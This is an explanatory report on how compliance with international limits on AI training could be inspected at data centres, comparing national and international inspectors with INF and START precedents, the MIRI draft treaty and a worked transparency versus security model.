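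Both sides would need to trust the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on simple designs, publish them, and take random samples apart to look for hidden functions. Inspectors would still have to visit to check that nobody had tampered with the sensors, and the host would escort them, as hosts did in nuclear inspections.

Much of this technology does not exist yet or is not secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security features of its own and AMD's chips. If a flaw were permanent, replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. However, the UK AI Security Institute has run a small pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which it tested AI safety without either side exposing its secrets.

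The simpler parts of an inspection are closer to being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites START's rules on monitoring factory gates as a model for data centres. Guards from both sides would watch the entrances so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed, and international inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside. The report estimates that joint gate monitoring could be ready in less than two years.

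*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further and rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and periodic visits cannot show what happens between them. It also notes an earlier finding that the most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring for active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The two ratings are compatible because inspectors could already count chips but could not yet be confident about what the chips had computed.

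### A draft treaty with American and Chinese inspectors

The most detailed proposal for who would inspect comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join.

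The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either side could refuse. The inspectors would check that the training code used only methods from an approved list. They could not remove data or storage devices. At sensitive sites, such as military data centres, inspections could rely more on instruments and give foreign inspectors less access.

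An international staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would set procedures and collect findings. It would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Both governments would also run their own verification efforts, built on their intelligence agencies. The arrangement is therefore much closer to INF practice than to the OPCW's, even though it includes an international body.

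The ban on removing data would not stop an inspector from remembering a clever training method. The approved list would reduce this problem, because a company limited to listed methods would have fewer secret ones in its code. But the inspectors would still see how the company combined those methods and what data it used.

Other countries would have more reason to object. If Japan or France declared a data centre, the United States and China would receive the findings, but the draft gives Japan and France no right to findings from American and Chinese sites. The OPCW's confidentiality rules prevent this kind of unequal intelligence gain.

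The draft is also weak on suspected cheating by either leading power. It allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year of suspected sites in any country, the same number as the INF Treaty's first annual quota of short-notice visits. The inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and both the inspected and requesting countries would have to approve the team. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which an INF host could not do at a declared site.

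Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they accept that risk because they consider an unrestricted race to superintelligence far more dangerous. A government that did not share this view would probably accept much less risk of leaks.

### The transparency and security trade-off

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman modelled this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). In their model, transparency means how well one state can see whether the other is keeping an agreement. Security means the host's ability to protect itself despite what its rival has seen. More transparency makes cheating harder but can expose the host's weaknesses. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

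Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement is worth 15 points to each of two states. A state that cheats gains 40 points if it escapes detection and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. At an 80 per cent chance of detection, the expected gain (0.2 × 40 = 8) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 10 = 8), so inspections deter cheating only if the chance is higher than that.

| Type of access | Chance of detecting cheating | Expected result of cheating | Security cost to the host | Can they agree? |
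|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power readings from outside | 30% | +25 | 1 | No, cheating pays |
| Inspectors count the chips | 60% | +10 | 5 | No, cheating pays |
| Rival inspectors read code and records | 85% | −2.5 | 25 | No, the cost exceeds 15 |
| A sealed device reads them and reports pass or fail | 85% | −2.5 | 8 | Yes, with 7 points to spare |

The sealed device makes agreement possible because it detects as much as the rival's inspectors but reveals less. Agreement would also be possible if both states valued it more. If they thought it was worth 30 points, they could tolerate even the rival's inspectors reading their code. Scher and colleagues take roughly this position.

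Suppose international inspectors read the same code and records instead, and the host thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that what they learn will reach its rival. The host's expected security loss falls from 25 to 10, which it can accept. But the rival no longer sees the evidence itself. If the inspectors reported only nine out of ten violations they found, the chance of exposure would be 76.5 per cent, and cheating would again be worthwhile. They would have to report more than 94 per cent of the violations they found for the agreement to hold.

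International staff therefore reduce the harm from inspections, but they are useful only if they are very reliable. A government that doubted their competence or independence might prefer its own inspectors despite the greater harm to security.

Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma*, drawing on a study by Vaynman and Volpe, that AI makes the trade-off particularly severe. A technology is hardest to monitor when its military and civilian uses look alike and both sectors use it widely. Inspectors then need to see more to tell the uses apart, and what they see is more likely to expose a military weakness. Hickey thinks large AI models have both problems, since a model that answers customers' questions could also help analyse intelligence.

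### How a data centre differs from a missile base

An INF inspector could identify an SS-20 with a tape measure, but a chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a banned model or answering users' questions. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the cabling can help inspectors tell the two apart, but many legal and illegal uses would still look alike.

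Information stolen during an AI inspection would also be more useful than information stolen during a missile inspection. A country whose spies learned the dimensions of an SS-25 still needed a missile industry to build one. But anyone who stole an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model if they had enough suitable chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

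Private companies own most large data centres and often rent them to other firms. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet monitors also watched a privately owned plant, the Hercules company's at Magna, but they stayed outside it, and Hercules was not storing confidential files for thousands of customers. A government that admitted inspectors to a cloud company's data centre would risk exposing other people's secrets as well as its own.

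An agreement between two countries also could not cover all of AI chip production. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The INF Treaty needed the consent of a few allied "basing countries", but an AI agreement would need the consent of many more states, some of them industrial competitors of the countries sending inspectors. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, perhaps like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwanese nuclear plants although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

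Speed is another important difference. Under the assumptions in the MIRI draft, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, while a data centre with 10,000 of them would need about 28 hours. An inspection team that arrived the day after might find every chip in its proper place and running a legal program.

Some of the INF and START controls would still work in these conditions:

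| Control | At a missile site | At a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts | Kept inspectors to the agreed route | Would work in much the same way |
| Examining inspectors' equipment | Easy with tape measures and scales | Harder, because electronic devices can have hidden functions |
| Equipment that the host operates | Inspectors could watch the escort take a photograph | Inspectors could not see whether the host had falsified a digital record |
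| Access based on the size of a room | Kept inspectors out of rooms too small for a missile | Of little use, because three standard AI servers exceed the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored chips |
| Monitoring the gates | Could catch a missile leaving | Could catch chips leaving, but not data sent by cable |
| Short-notice visits | Could catch launchers that were hard to move | Could confirm the number of chips, but might miss a finished training run |

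Host-operated equipment is the control that would change most in AI inspections. Having the host operate the camera in INF inspections protected the host without weakening the check much, because the inspectors stood beside the object being photographed. Inspectors checking a computer record would have only the record, so either both sides would need to vet the device that made it, or the inspecting side would need to operate its own device under the host's supervision.

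CargoScan at Votkinsk raised a similar difficulty, because the image that identified a permitted missile also exposed its design. Data centre inspections would usually have this problem, since almost any record detailed enough to settle a serious doubt would also be worth stealing.

### Inspecting one data centre twice

Suppose an American company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and says it uses them only for inference. The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors arrive at the end of a 30-day month, check the serial numbers and seals, and compare the site's power readings with the company's list of jobs.

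The chips are all there, but 5 per cent of their capacity that month seems to have gone on work that no declared job explains. That is 360,000 chip-hours, and a banned run would need about 280,000. The cause could be a violation, a faulty meter, inefficient software or a secret government job that the company left off the list. To find out, the inspectors need detailed records for those hours, and the records contain customers' data.

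In one version of this visit, the inspectors are Chinese officers, and an American team has the same rights at a data centre in China. Escorts stay with the Chinese officers throughout. The officers also notice how the company cools and connects its chips and how careful the guards are. They may report all this to Beijing, where analysts can combine it with what China already knows from satellites and spies.

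The company refuses to show the Chinese team its detailed records, and the US government supports the refusal. The team goes home without an explanation for the gap. Beijing believes the measurement because its own people made it, but other countries don't know whether to believe it, because China has an obvious interest in accusing an American company and the United States has an equally obvious interest in denying the charge. If the Chinese officers had found nothing wrong, most countries would have believed them, because a rival has little reason to cover up for the company.

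Having an American team in China, as well as a Chinese team in the United States, gives both governments a reason to behave well. If China makes a weak accusation, the United States can respond with one of its own, and if the United States withholds too much, China can withhold more too. This kind of reciprocity helped at Votkinsk and Magna, but it might not be enough if one country's data centres held much more valuable secrets than the other's.

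In the other version, the inspectors work for an international agency that forbids them to tell any government what they learn. The company is more willing to show them the records, and they find that technicians were testing replacement chips. The agency tells its members that it has explained the gap and that the site is in compliance.

Every member receives the same short finding, and a country with no AI industry has as much reason to believe it as any other member. China may be less satisfied, because it cannot see the records and may wonder whether an inspector sympathetic to the United States accepted a convenient explanation. After what happened to UNSCOM, the United States might worry that an inspector was secretly reporting to China.

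| | Chinese national team | International staff |
|---|---|---|
| What they learn | The size of the gap, and whatever they notice on the escorted route | The size of the gap and its probable cause |
| Who receives the details | The Chinese government | The agency |
| Who would believe an accusation | China, and perhaps its close partners | Most countries, if they trust the agency |
| Who would believe a clean result | China and most other countries | Most countries, but perhaps not China |

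The international team does better in this example because the company gives it more access. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because American companies might fear an inspector who had once worked for a competitor as much as they feared a Chinese officer. If the company gave both teams the same records, the Chinese team's finding would reassure Beijing more, but its inspection would harm the company more.

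### The case for each model

The best reason to use national inspectors is that the two countries with the most advanced AI would each have to be convinced that the other was complying, and each would trust its own people most. National inspectors could also start sooner. The United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency and began inspecting within seven months of the signing of the INF Treaty, whereas an international agency would first need staff, a budget and members. Both governments would keep spying on each other's AI projects whichever inspectors were used, so forbidding international inspectors to report to their own governments might protect less information than intended.

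National inspectors are less suitable once many countries and companies take part. A government might tolerate its main rival learning something about its data centres if it learned similar things about the rival's. Companies would give up information and get nothing in return, as would a smaller country whose own inspectors had no important sites to visit.

The case for international inspectors is that countries and companies would have more reason to open their sites to an organisation that had to keep their secrets, and that its accusations would carry more weight in a dispute. But the organisation would need clear authority to look beyond declared sites. Baker describes how the negotiators of IAEA inspections assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret nuclear plants and report them. That assumption failed in Iraq, where part of the secret programme was in buildings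 next to ones the IAEA was inspecting.

Recruiting would be difficult under either model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. OSIA faced a similar shortage in 1988 and hired former attachés because they knew Soviet forces. Many of the best-qualified AI inspectors would have worked for a company they had to inspect, or for one of its competitors, so an AI inspectorate would have to consider commercial conflicts of interest as well as national loyalty.

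A mixed arrangement could divide the work according to how much each task reveals. American and Chinese inspectors could count chips, watch the gates and check seals at each other's sites, since these tasks would reveal little about the models. International staff could operate sealed equipment, vetted by both sides, that examines code and data. Every member would receive the same brief result. This is almost the reverse of the MIRI draft, in which national inspectors read the training code.

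Such a division would not fully satisfy either government, because each would still have to trust a check that it could not repeat. They would also need a procedure for unexplained results like the 5 per cent gap. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then, if necessary, conducting a focused investigation or temporarily pausing the chips. The MIRI draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

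Switching chips off is a useful fallback that missile inspectors did not have. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are off without seeing any code, and a host with a secret to protect can give up computing time instead of opening its records. But the lost time would be expensive for a large company, so a rival could abuse the procedure by pretending to have doubts.

The mixed arrangement seems the most promising of the three for an agreement that includes the leading AI powers and many other countries, but it depends on equipment that engineers have not yet shown to be secure against a determined government. Until they do, people could count chips and guard gates, but the parties would have to either accept weak checks on what the chips were doing or give inspectors access to valuable secrets.

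### The position in December 2026

No treaty yet gives one country's officers, or an international agency, the right to inspect data centres for compliance with limits on AI. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

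A week later the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

The terms "independent oversight" and "independent checks" do not specify who would employ the inspectors, whether they could enter a data centre or what they could tell their own governments, though both sound closer to an international inspectorate than to rival national teams.

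The United States and China would have to accept any serious inspection system, and they have not agreed on one. The dialogue that Trump, Putin and Xi announced in Shenzhen in November concerns nuclear risks. If talks on AI inspections begin, the history that Baker reviews suggests starting modestly. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected whole nuclear industries, and American and Soviet officers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Similarly, each country might start by declaring a few large data centres and letting visitors count the chips.
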